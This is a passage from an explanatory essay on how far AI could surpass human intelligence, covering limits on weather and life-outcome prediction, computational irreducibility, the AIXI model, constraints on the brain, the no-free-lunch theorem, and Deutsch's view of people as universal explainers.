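After ten halvings, the boxes would be about 10 metres wide and the forecast would reach to within ten minutes of the 14-day limit, so any further halvings could add no more than ten minutes. Lorenz's own calculations gave a forecast horizon of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Meteorologists believe that the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of air and water, behave in this way, but Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether they strictly do. The question is related to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

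### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated the limit for the real atmosphere in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They ran the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts many times from slightly different starting states. In one set of runs, the starting states differed by about as much as the uncertainty left by present-day measurements. In the other, they differed by a tenth as much. The researchers then measured how long the forecasts in each set took to become as different from one another as the weather on randomly chosen days.

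With present-day uncertainty, the weather forecasts lasted 10 to 12 days. With a tenth of that uncertainty, they lasted 14 to 15 days, a gain of three to five days. Errors grew at a similar rate in a second model with a finer grid, though the team could run only one pair of forecasts with it.

Zhang and colleagues found that a simple equation described the growth well. If ε is the error as a share of its maximum, then

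dε/d*t* = (*a*ε + *b*)(1 − ε).

The term *a*ε represents ordinary exponential growth. The constant *b* represents errors that keep arising from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms, however accurate the starting state. While ε is small, the error grows as though it had started at ε₀ + *b*/*a* instead of ε₀. Once ε₀ is well below *b*/*a*, measuring the starting state more accurately has almost no effect. The team estimates that it might add only hours or minutes to the forecast range.

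The current ten-day limit on useful weather forecasts comes mostly from the data and the models. Thirty years before the study, the limit was seven days. Zhang and colleagues attribute the two-week limit to the atmosphere itself, and they think gaining the remaining days could take decades. Halving today's measurement error would add about two days. Forecasts could therefore reach roughly half again as far ahead as the best human baseline, which already includes supercomputers and satellites. There is much less room to improve forecasts of small features, because patterns less than 200 kilometres across become unpredictable in under three days.

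However, both forecasts in each comparison came from the same model, so the experiment measures how quickly the model's own weather diverges. The two-week figure is right only if real errors grow as they do in the model. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also found signs that errors in large-scale patterns, which are easier to observe, may often limit forecasts of medium-sized weather systems.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model that predicts the weather from patterns in past records. They ran GraphCast from the recorded weather at 732 starting times in 2020, compared the forecasts with what actually happened, and repeatedly made small changes to the starting state to reduce the error. The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement error, but they reduced the average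 error at ten days by 86 per cent. In 61 cases that they tuned over a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

No forecaster could have used these starting states, because finding them required data on the following weeks' weather. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such states exist but leave open whether anyone could identify them in advance. The precision required suggests that this would be extremely difficult. Beyond 14 days, the necessary adjustments were too fine for ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, to represent accurately. The researchers needed roughly twice as many, and no weather instrument measures to even seven.

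The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error four days into the forecast fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Their earlier study of a single heatwave found similar gains in both models.

Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather patterns, so the absence of the butterfly effect in AI models may be realistic. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, instead attribute its absence to training records that leave out the small, fast processes through which errors grow. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere, where the team could choose what to leave out, networks trained only on the large, slow variables lacked the effect. Networks of the same design trained on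 all the variables showed something close to it, but their forecasts of the large variables were about seven times worse.

The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version forecasts usefully for 9.3 days and doesn't show rapid error growth. The 1-hour version does, and its forecasts are useful for only two days. So GraphCast's slow error growth is weak evidence about the real atmosphere, although Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that physics-based models have shortcomings too. Two weeks remains the best-supported estimate of how far ahead anyone could forecast day-to-day weather in practice.

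Their paper also describes a supposed limit on weather forecasting that applied only to one method. Earlier researchers estimated that forecasting from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. They assumed a forecaster would look for a past day that closely matched today and predict that the same weather would follow. Neural networks instead learn general patterns, and after training on about 40 years of records, they outperform the best physics-based models on many measures.

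### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The best-known test of prediction in social science is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Researchers had interviewed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth to age nine and recorded nearly 13,000 items about each. Contestants used this data to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

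The organisers gave the contestants the age-15 outcomes for half the families and tested the predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back. Many of the 160 teams that submitted predictions used advanced machine learning. For grades and hardship, the best predictions had only about a fifth less squared error than predicting the average for every family. For the other four outcomes, they had about a twentieth less. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the winners. Three of the variables described the mother, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

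So many teams with different methods did about equally badly that a poor choice of method is unlikely to explain the results. But all the teams learned from the same data, which covered only about 2,100 families and had six times as many recorded items as families. With so few examples, any method would struggle to learn how rare combinations of circumstances affect a child.

Lundberg and colleagues investigated the failure in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They interviewed 40 of the families at length and divided the prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises because a method is trained on only a limited number of families. Irreducible error would remain even with unlimited families, because families with identical survey answers can have different outcomes. It comes partly from events after the last survey, which nobody could have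 recorded by age nine, and partly from circumstances that the survey omitted or measured badly.

Someone who has only the survey cannot reduce this second part, but a better survey could make some of it predictable, just as the unread poll in the earlier example improved on a supposedly perfect forecast. The Challenge therefore shows a limit of the data, but not how much of the error comes from the world itself. It also doesn't show how close people are to the ceiling, because its baseline was a regression rather than the judgement of a person such as a teacher who knew the child.

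### Processes with no shortcut

Sometimes an outcome is hard to predict even though no information is missing. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it does is to run it step by step. The planets' motion is reducible to a good approximation, because an astronomer can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without working through every day in between.

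Wolfram's favourite example, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), is Rule 30, which colours a grid of cells one row at a time. The first row is white except for one black cell in the middle. Each later cell depends on the row above. If the cell directly above or its right-hand neighbour is black, the new cell takes the opposite colour to the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise, it copies that neighbour. The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues without any obvious pattern. In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours in the row above is black. This rule looks just as simple, but a short formula gives the colour of any cell in the millionth row without working through the earlier rows.

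Wolfram thinks that processes like Rule 30 are common in nature and society, and that no intelligence can predict their outcomes faster than they unfold. He had no proof of this for Rule 30 itself, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the *n*th cell of the middle column takes effort that grows at least in proportion to *n*.

Even if he is right, irreducibility does not keep fast machines near the human level. Computing *n* rows takes roughly *n*² cell updates, so a computer a thousand times as fast can get about 32 times as far down in the same time. The limit is much more severe when the process is already running in the world, because an agent must simulate it faster than it happens to forecast it. That may be impossible for an economy if the result depends on the thoughts of millions of people.

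But a forecaster often doesn't need every detail. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some patterns of Wolfram's kind become predictable when one looks at blocks of cells instead of single cells. One of the patterns they simplified this way can carry out any computation, so it is irreducible in its details.

### Judging one task at a time

None of these limits applies to every task, and some writers who take them seriously draw narrower conclusions than Narayanan and Kapoor. Heninger and Johnson use chaos to show that particular abilities, above all long-range prediction, have ceilings. They cautiously extend the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or regularly, and nobody has established whether chaos carries uncertainty from atoms to a person's decisions. If it does, in some situations even a superintelligence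 could not predict how someone would respond, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar view in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists "intrinsic complexity" among the factors that would limit what additional intelligence could achieve. He thinks some systems are so unpredictable or chaotic that even the most powerful AI could not predict them much better than today's people and computers can. His example is the three-body problem, in which three objects such as stars pull on one another by gravity. He thinks a very powerful AI could generally predict their motion only slightly further ahead than is possible today.

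Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. The two views are compatible because how much unpredictability matters depends on what an agent is trying to do. A biologist doesn't need to predict the movement of every molecule in a patient to cure a disease.

### Predicting averages, measuring more and steering

An agent can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when it cannot predict the system's path. Nobody can tell where Heninger's ball will be after 20 bounces, but a physicist can calculate what share of a thousand balls will still be between the disks. Heninger and Johnson accept this and add that a superintelligence might make such predictions better than people do. But they also describe chaotic systems whose statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

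Weather forecasters already use statistics in this way. They run a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states and convert the spread of results into probabilities. Palmer notes that predictability varies from day to day, so a narrow spread shows when a forecast deserves more trust. Relief agencies now send supplies when the probability of a disaster exceeds a threshold they set in advance. Forecasters who could better tell predictable situations from unpredictable ones would make more valuable decisions, even if they could forecast no further ahead.

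Better sensors can also reduce error that seemed irreducible. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, a commenter pointed out that a coin toss is random to a person but not to a robot with a high-speed camera. A superintelligence might predict better than people by collecting more information. This reply is strong where relevant facts exist and nobody has collected them, as in the families' lives. It is much weaker for weather beyond two weeks, where the constant *b* limits the gain from more precise measurement.

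The most serious objection to arguments from chaos is that an agent can act on a system as well as predict it. Heninger claims that no one can plan to do consistently well in a system they cannot predict. But he also observes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it safely. A commenter replied that this refutes his claim, because the 12-bounce limit on prediction does not cap the score. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay made the same point more generally, that intelligence is about steering the world towards chosen outcomes.

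The pinball example shows why steering is easier than predicting. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and return it to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. If the ball strikes each disk nearly head on, the error grows to about half a millimetre before the next nudge reduces it again. The player can keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead. Fusion reactors work on this principle. The hot gas inside them is extremely chaotic, but fast control systems correct its movements before they grow.

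The commenter added that the sensitivity that makes a system hard to predict also lets a small push have a large effect. If a butterfly can start a hurricane, another flap somewhere could prevent one. But choosing the right flap weeks ahead would require a forecast that chaos makes impossible. Steering works when an agent can observe the results quickly and has enough power over the system to correct its mistakes.

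Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion differ on these conditions. Someone who forecasts an election usually cannot influence it, so irreducible error directly limits the forecast's accuracy. A persuader can change approach after hearing each reply, like the player who nudges the ball after each bounce. Unpredictable human behaviour is therefore a weaker reason to expect a low ceiling on persuasion than on forecasting.

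## The case that the ceiling lies far above humans

The arguments from hardness and unpredictability show that ceilings exist, but they seldom show how far below them humans are. Genewein and colleagues think the distance is large. In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026, revised November), they accept the limits from physics and complexity theory but consider a plateau near human intelligence unlikely. They think the level AI reaches may depend instead on how long developers can keep adding computing power and how much each addition still achieves as research gets harder. Their case rests on the advantages computers have over brains and on a mathematical theory of the best possible agent.

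### How far the known limits are from the brain

The report sorts the limits on a superintelligence into six groups. The first group, physics, includes the speed of light, the energy cost of erasing information, Bremermann's limit on how fast a given amount of matter can compute, and the Bekenstein bound on how much information a region of space with a given energy can hold.

By a rough calculation, the brain is far from the energy limit on computation. At body temperature, erasing one binary digit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase some 7 × 10²¹ digits a second. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the DeepMind report, quoted estimates in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that the brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand digits, the same power could in principle support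 at least 700 times as many operations. The brain is also far below the limit on signal speed. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times as fast.

Two more groups of limits concern the physical world. Experimenting and building take time, so even a superintelligent biologist would have to wait for cells to grow. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible, but nobody could assemble them with a finite amount of energy. The fourth group, ignorance and imprecise measurement, covers the limits that chaos and missing facts place on prediction.

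The last two groups are complexity theory and logic. Logic includes the halting problem and Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved from those axioms.

Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from such a list whether a superintelligence could simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate and wildlife. The most useful theorems would show that even good approximations are hard to compute, as Håstad's does for 3-SAT, but there are few of these. For many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximation can be by finding one and running it.

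If theory cannot rule out a cure for ageing, it usually cannot show that one is possible either, so its limits weaken the optimistic case as well as the pessimistic one.

### The best possible agent

The mathematical theory starts by defining intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition that Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with an observation and a numerical reward.

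One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time, so the theory already allows for errors that no agent can avoid.

To get a single score, Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results in every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces these four numbers for *k* = 1 to 4 and gives 58 next.

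Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, is a precise measure of how simple something is, namely the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print a zero over and over. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a *K* of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

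The score of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. Each extra digit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 digits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 has a weight of about a millionth.

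Hutter calls the agent with the highest possible score AIXI. It starts by treating each of these environments as a possible description of its world, weighted as in the formula. After each observation, it raises the weight of the environments that made the observation likely and lowers the weight of the rest. It then works out the expected reward of every possible plan, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats the process after the next observation. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it will give up some reward now for information that should bring more later.

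AIXI makes its predictions by a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, and mathematicians have proved how good these predictions are. Suppose a process μ generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and a program can calculate its probabilities. Let *p*ₙ be the true probability that the *n*th digit is 0, given the digits before it, and let *q*ₙ be the probability that Solomonoff's method gives. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states the bound as

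Σ E[(*q*ₙ − *p*ₙ)²] ≤ ½ × *K*(μ) × ln 2,

where E means the expected value and the sum runs over the whole infinite sequence. Each term is the avoidable part of a Brier score. If the shortest description of the process takes 1,000 digits, the terms add up to at most about 347, however many forecasts the method makes. Over a million forecasts, that is an average of less than 0.00035 each.

If the process involves no chance, the bound limits the number of wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts the limit at about 1.4 times the length of any program that generates the sequence. A short program generates the middle column of Rule 30, Wolfram's example of an unpredictable pattern. If that program takes 300 digits, Solomonoff's method will make at most about 420 mistakes and then predict every later cell correctly.

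No real forecaster could do this, because the method ignores how much computation it needs. It has to consider every program, including those that never stop, and no program can calculate *K* in general. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason. Some algorithms approximate it and improve with more computing power, which suggests that the scale continues smoothly above the human level. But Genewein and colleagues note that the simplest of them need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence, so the hardness of problems could still limit intelligence in practice.

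### Why the maximum does not show where people are

Intelligence, by this definition, has a maximum, which AIXI reaches. Measuring how far humans fall below it would also require the human score, which nobody has. *Universal Intelligence* suggests that people would do well in extremely simple environments but leaves open how they would do in complex ones. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so people might even score lower than some learning algorithms. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from a measure nobody can compute exactly is not straightforward.

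The score also depends on the reference computer, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that any agent whose behaviour a program can reproduce, even a thermostat, can score almost the maximum if the reference computer is chosen to suit it. They construct a computer that gives great weight to a world where any departure from that agent's behaviour brings zero reward for ever. With the same computer, the original AIXI can score close to the minimum.

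Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective unless someone finds a natural choice of computer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The choice of computer matters less for Solomonoff's bound, because switching computers changes *K* by at most a fixed amount.

Even with an agreed computer, the score would be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 digits, perfect play would add at most 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score. AIXI is also not the best agent at every task, because it starts with no knowledge of the Earth and agents that have such knowledge can beat it here. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car that AIXI controlled. The highest average over all environments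 therefore doesn't set the limit on how well a car can be driven.

In 2012, Hutter doubted that people are close to the limit of intelligence. He saw no good arguments for placing them near the top of even the biological scale. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people are more intelligent than dogs, so he found it plausible that the series continues beyond people. But he could not rule out that "we are already near-optimal goal achievers," partly because behaviour that seemed irrational often makes sense once someone identifies the goal behind it.

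That extrapolation is weak by itself, since even the most intelligent being possible could look down on less intelligent ones. The timing of civilisation is better evidence. If intelligence rose gradually, the first species able to build a civilisation would probably have done so soon after reaching the necessary level, wherever the maximum was. Human success is therefore not evidence that people are near the maximum. Hutter pointed out that even if they are, a tiny lead in intelligence might decide which agents survive in a society of nearly perfect ones.

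### What limited the human brain

Human ability depends on the brain as well as on the problem. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes several physical constraints on brains. Anthropologists have suggested that the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. Energy is another constraint. An adult's brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the calories the body burns at rest, and a newborn's uses 65 per cent.

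Signals also have further to travel in larger brains, and speeding them up takes a lot of energy. Doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals, doubles its energy use but makes the signals only about 40 per cent faster.

Making the parts smaller does not solve the problem, because thin axons are noisy. Nerve cells produce their signals with ion channels, tiny valves that sometimes open by accident. These accidents average out only in axons thick enough to have many channels. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, and some axons in the human brain are already close to that. Evolution has to keep working with these parts, which are half a billion years old, whereas engineers who reach such a limit can switch to a new technology.

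These constraints have nothing to do with how hard mathematics or persuasion is. If food, childbirth and noisy axons stopped the brain from improving, it would be a coincidence for that limit to fall just where the problems themselves allow no further progress. This is a reason to expect room for improvement beyond the human level on tasks in general, but not on particular tasks that have a low ceiling, such as guessing lottery numbers.

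An opposing argument is that intelligence allowed humans to dominate every other large animal, so natural selection should have kept increasing it until a further increase was worth little. On this view, the brain's present size is evidence that returns to intelligence had already fallen.

Some biological evidence supports this. Scientific American reports that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals use the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, though their brains look very different. When separate lines of evolution arrive at the same design, there is often little room to improve it. Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

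But natural selection favours a trait only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and both were specific to the lives of early humans. Ten per cent more brain tissue of the same kind would raise a resting person's energy needs by about 2 per cent. Where food was scarce, selection would favour the extra tissue only if it led to more surviving children. It would not favour a doubled ability to prove theorems unless that also helped people find food or raise a family. Group living weakened selection further, because people could benefit from a clever neighbour's ideas without having a larger brain themselves. These evolutionary constraints do not apply to a data centre that uses 2 per cent more electricity.

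Natural selection also had little time to work on many modern skills. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or some 200 generations, and most people could not read until the last two centuries. Differences between people also suggest that the species had not reached a limit. Some mathematicians solve problems that almost nobody else can, though their brains need about as much food as anyone's and faced the same size limit at birth. So the average person is well below what even a human brain can do, but this doesn't show how much further intelligence could go beyond the best people.

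The circuits that bees and crows share are better evidence of a limit, but the limit is on what nerve cells can do, so it does not apply to a machine made of other parts.

### What computers can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list advantages that digital systems have over people and that grow as computers improve. Digital systems can take in information faster (today's language models read several books in seconds), think faster, and hold more in working memory. They can also move to better hardware, while a person keeps the same brain.

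The ability to copy AI systems may matter most. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Once a developer has trained an AI system, anyone with the files and enough computers can run another copy that knows everything the first one learned. Copies can also share what they learn afterwards by exchanging records of their experience or the changes that learning makes to their networks.

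Not all of these advantages amount to greater intelligence. Hutter separates intelligence from speed. An agent that thinks faster than its surroundings change can reflect longer before each action, so it should decide better. But it also receives less new information for each hour of thinking, and there may be a limit to what anyone can conclude from a fixed set of facts.

A simple test of where speed helps is to give a person more time. A chess player usually plays better with an hour for a move than with ten seconds, but an hour of thought doesn't improve a lottery player's chances. If extra time improves a person's results, that person was below the ceiling, and a faster machine of equal ability should beat them under the same time limit.

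Running many AI systems could have a similar effect even if no single system ever became much more capable than a person. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AI workers developers can run might grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn 1,000 into 625,000 in two years. This matters for their argument because they require superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts. They leave open which tasks a group of similar systems can do better than one of its members.

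Digital systems have disadvantages too. Brains may use energy more efficiently. Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist whom the report cites, argues that people also benefit from communicating slowly. Because speech carries so little information, people have to form simplified models of the world and of one another, which a machine that exchanges data quickly may never need to do.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

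Some critics think no machine could be better than people at nearly everything, because every gain in one ability brings a loss in another. They appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. A searcher who may open two boxes will find one coin on average, even if they use the first result to choose the second box, because the contents of one box give no information about the others.

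The critics extend this to evolution and intelligence in general. They argue that no animal could outrun, outswim and outbreed every other species in its habitat, because each adaptation gets in the way of others. In the same way, a mind that suits one kind of problem will be worse at another, and a generalist will lose to specialists. On this view, superintelligence is impossible for the same reason.

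The theorem does not support this conclusion, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem, and in most of them past observations don't help predict future ones. The real world contains patterns. Suppose that either all three boxes hold a coin or none does. Someone who notices this can open one box and stop if it is empty, while someone who does not will waste effort on the others. If the theorem ruled out a machine that beats people at ordinary tasks, it would also rule out people who beat lizards at them.

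Trade-offs still exist, as the super-animal shows. An AI system of a given size cannot store everything, and a small chess program can devote all its capacity to chess. But a trade-off is unavoidable only for a system that already makes the best possible use of its resources, and the brain's limits give no reason to think that people use theirs that well. A machine could be worse than the best specialist program at every task and still be better than people at all of them.

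Computers also avoid part of the trade-off between generality and specialization that animals face. A dolphin cannot grow legs to walk on land, but a general AI system can start a chess program when it needs one and close it afterwards. Such a system needs more memory than any one specialist, which raises its cost but does not lower its performance.

### The abstraction barrier

A different obstacle could keep AI near the human level even if the ceiling is far away. Developers train AI systems mostly on text and other material people have made, so the systems learn the concepts people already have. Alexander Lerchner, another co-author of the DeepMind report, suggests the systems may be unable to form new basic concepts. In his view, computation cannot discover such concepts without a being that experiences the world and connects symbols to it. Genewein and colleagues call this obstacle the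 abstraction barrier.

In one thought experiment, developers train a modern AI system on as much text as today's systems receive, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. According to the report, the system would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If so, AI's rapid progress on tests may come from mastering what people already know, and it could slow once there is no more of it to learn.

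The thought experiment sets a standard that people do not meet either. No scholar before Newton's time came close to general relativity. The theory took many generations of physicists and mathematicians, who could run experiments and build on one another's results. A fair comparison would give the machine instruments, time and colleagues as well.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a narrower test, in which an AI system would have to produce general relativity from only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025 he said that AI systems clearly could not do this. That is evidence about 2025 systems, but it doesn't show what later training methods could achieve.

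DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without human examples, by playing against itself starting from only the rules. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which had also studied human games, played a move in 2016 that surprised experts and turned out to be highly effective. Genewein and colleagues describe such achievements as exploration within a space that people defined by supplying the rules. Finding new concepts in raw observations of nature is a larger step, and they think it may require systems that learn by interacting with the world.

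Such systems would have to check their new concepts by experiment, so they might progress no faster than laboratory work, but they could still go beyond what people know. The abstraction barrier may be a weakness of one way of training AI, but it is not a ceiling on intelligence.

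## Which human level is meant: one person, a large group, or people using machines

A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster than any unaided person, but not faster than a person using the calculator. Similarly, disagreement about how far AI can surpass humans comes partly from comparing it with different humans. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people are near the ceiling in forecasting and persuasion, compare AI with very different humans than Genewein and colleagues, who think the ceiling is distant.

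In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. They think what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people get it from technology rather than biology. Modern humans differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. On this view, they are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology, and AI is one more tool that adds to what people can do.

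Genewein and colleagues instead require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of work. The superintelligence must also finish in perhaps a tenth of the experts' ten years. Genewein and colleagues limit the technology to 2010 because people could otherwise reach any level of performance by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

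How much such a group raises the baseline depends on the task. Twenty thousand biologists can test thousands of drug candidates at once, but 20,000 chess players discussing one move would probably play little better than the strongest few among them. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by counting the best result that a group of any size, including a single person, could achieve.

### When people may use any machine

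Suppose an AI system scores 90 on a test. A person who can copy its answers can also score at least 90, so no system can beat people who make the best use of it. This is true of every task, including chess, where unaided people lose badly to machines, so it doesn't show how far the ceiling is above unaided people. People using machines improve as the machines do, and would reach even a very distant ceiling as soon as the machines did.

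Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have its help to argue that people can keep control of AI. They think control is much easier if AI is no more capable than those people. But someone who copies an AI's answers without being able to check them scores as well as the AI but has very little control over it. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that people who must approve every decision may end up as a rubber stamp, and they recommend audits, monitoring and limits on what systems can access.

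Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are easier to test because they concern trained people, alone or in teams, using "simple automated tools". An experiment could disprove them once someone specifies which tools count as simple. A spreadsheet presumably counts, but a language model that writes the forecast does not.

### Could people understand anything a machine can?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks people are universal explainers who can understand anything that can be understood. If so, no AI could have ideas that are permanently beyond people. Patel asked him to defend this view in *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast.

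Deutsch starts with hardware, arguing that a brain can in principle run any program because a person with enough time and paper can follow any list of simple instructions. Brains can therefore differ from other computers only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

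The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no computer could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, a claim he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

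Deutsch's claim is about which ideas people could eventually reach, however long they took. Even if he is right, people could be far below the ceiling on any task with a deadline. He says that many travelling salesman problems would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve.

The hardware argument also applies to other animals. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. What a brain can understand must then depend on its software, so Deutsch's argument works only if human software is universal too. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these adults could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they could, apart from those with brain damage, if they acquired the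 necessary knowledge and culture. He compared them to an English speaker who could learn Mandarin but doesn't want to badly enough.

In the LessWrong forum discussion *Why do people think humans are stupid*, DragonGod takes a position close to Deutsch's. One commenter asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner. If there is a sharp boundary, someone should be able to say where it lies, and if ability increases gradually, a machine could surpass the cleverest human. People's inability to name an idea beyond human reach is not good evidence for universality, because nobody could name such an idea even if it existed.

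### Understanding that takes too long

The usual reply to Deutsch is that real people have limited time and memory. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes an ant with billions of years to live and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

The same limit applies to people. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. Nobody would live long enough to read an explanation that took ten billion words and couldn't be shortened. Some mathematical proofs are already too long to read. In 2016 a computer produced a proof of about 200 terabytes. It shows that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is given one of two colours, there must be three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* of the same colour with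 *a*² + *b*² = *c*². People understand the method and trust the programs that check the proof, but nobody can follow it line by line.

Deutsch's defenders can answer that a good explanation is short. A physicist, for example, can explain the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term Explanatory Optimism for the conjecture that people could understand everything a neural network does, given enough time, concise explanations and memory aids. The alternative is that some networks use "alien concepts" that affect their output but no human can grasp. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defends this alternative, noting that an engineer could in principle rewrite any network as a huge tree of "if" statements, and people could read each statement without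 understanding the whole.

Nobody knows whether every useful idea has an explanation short enough for a person to understand in a lifetime. If some ideas don't, they are in practice beyond human reach, even if the length of a human life is the only obstacle.

### Culture and the single brain

Most of what any person knows came from other people. *Limits to Learning*, an essay based largely on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), argues that human power comes mainly from this accumulated culture. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, and none of their clever mathematicians invented anything as convenient as the Hindu-Arabic numerals that arrived from elsewhere. Arctic explorers starved where the Inuit lived comfortably, because the explorers had not learned how to build igloos or hunt the local animals.

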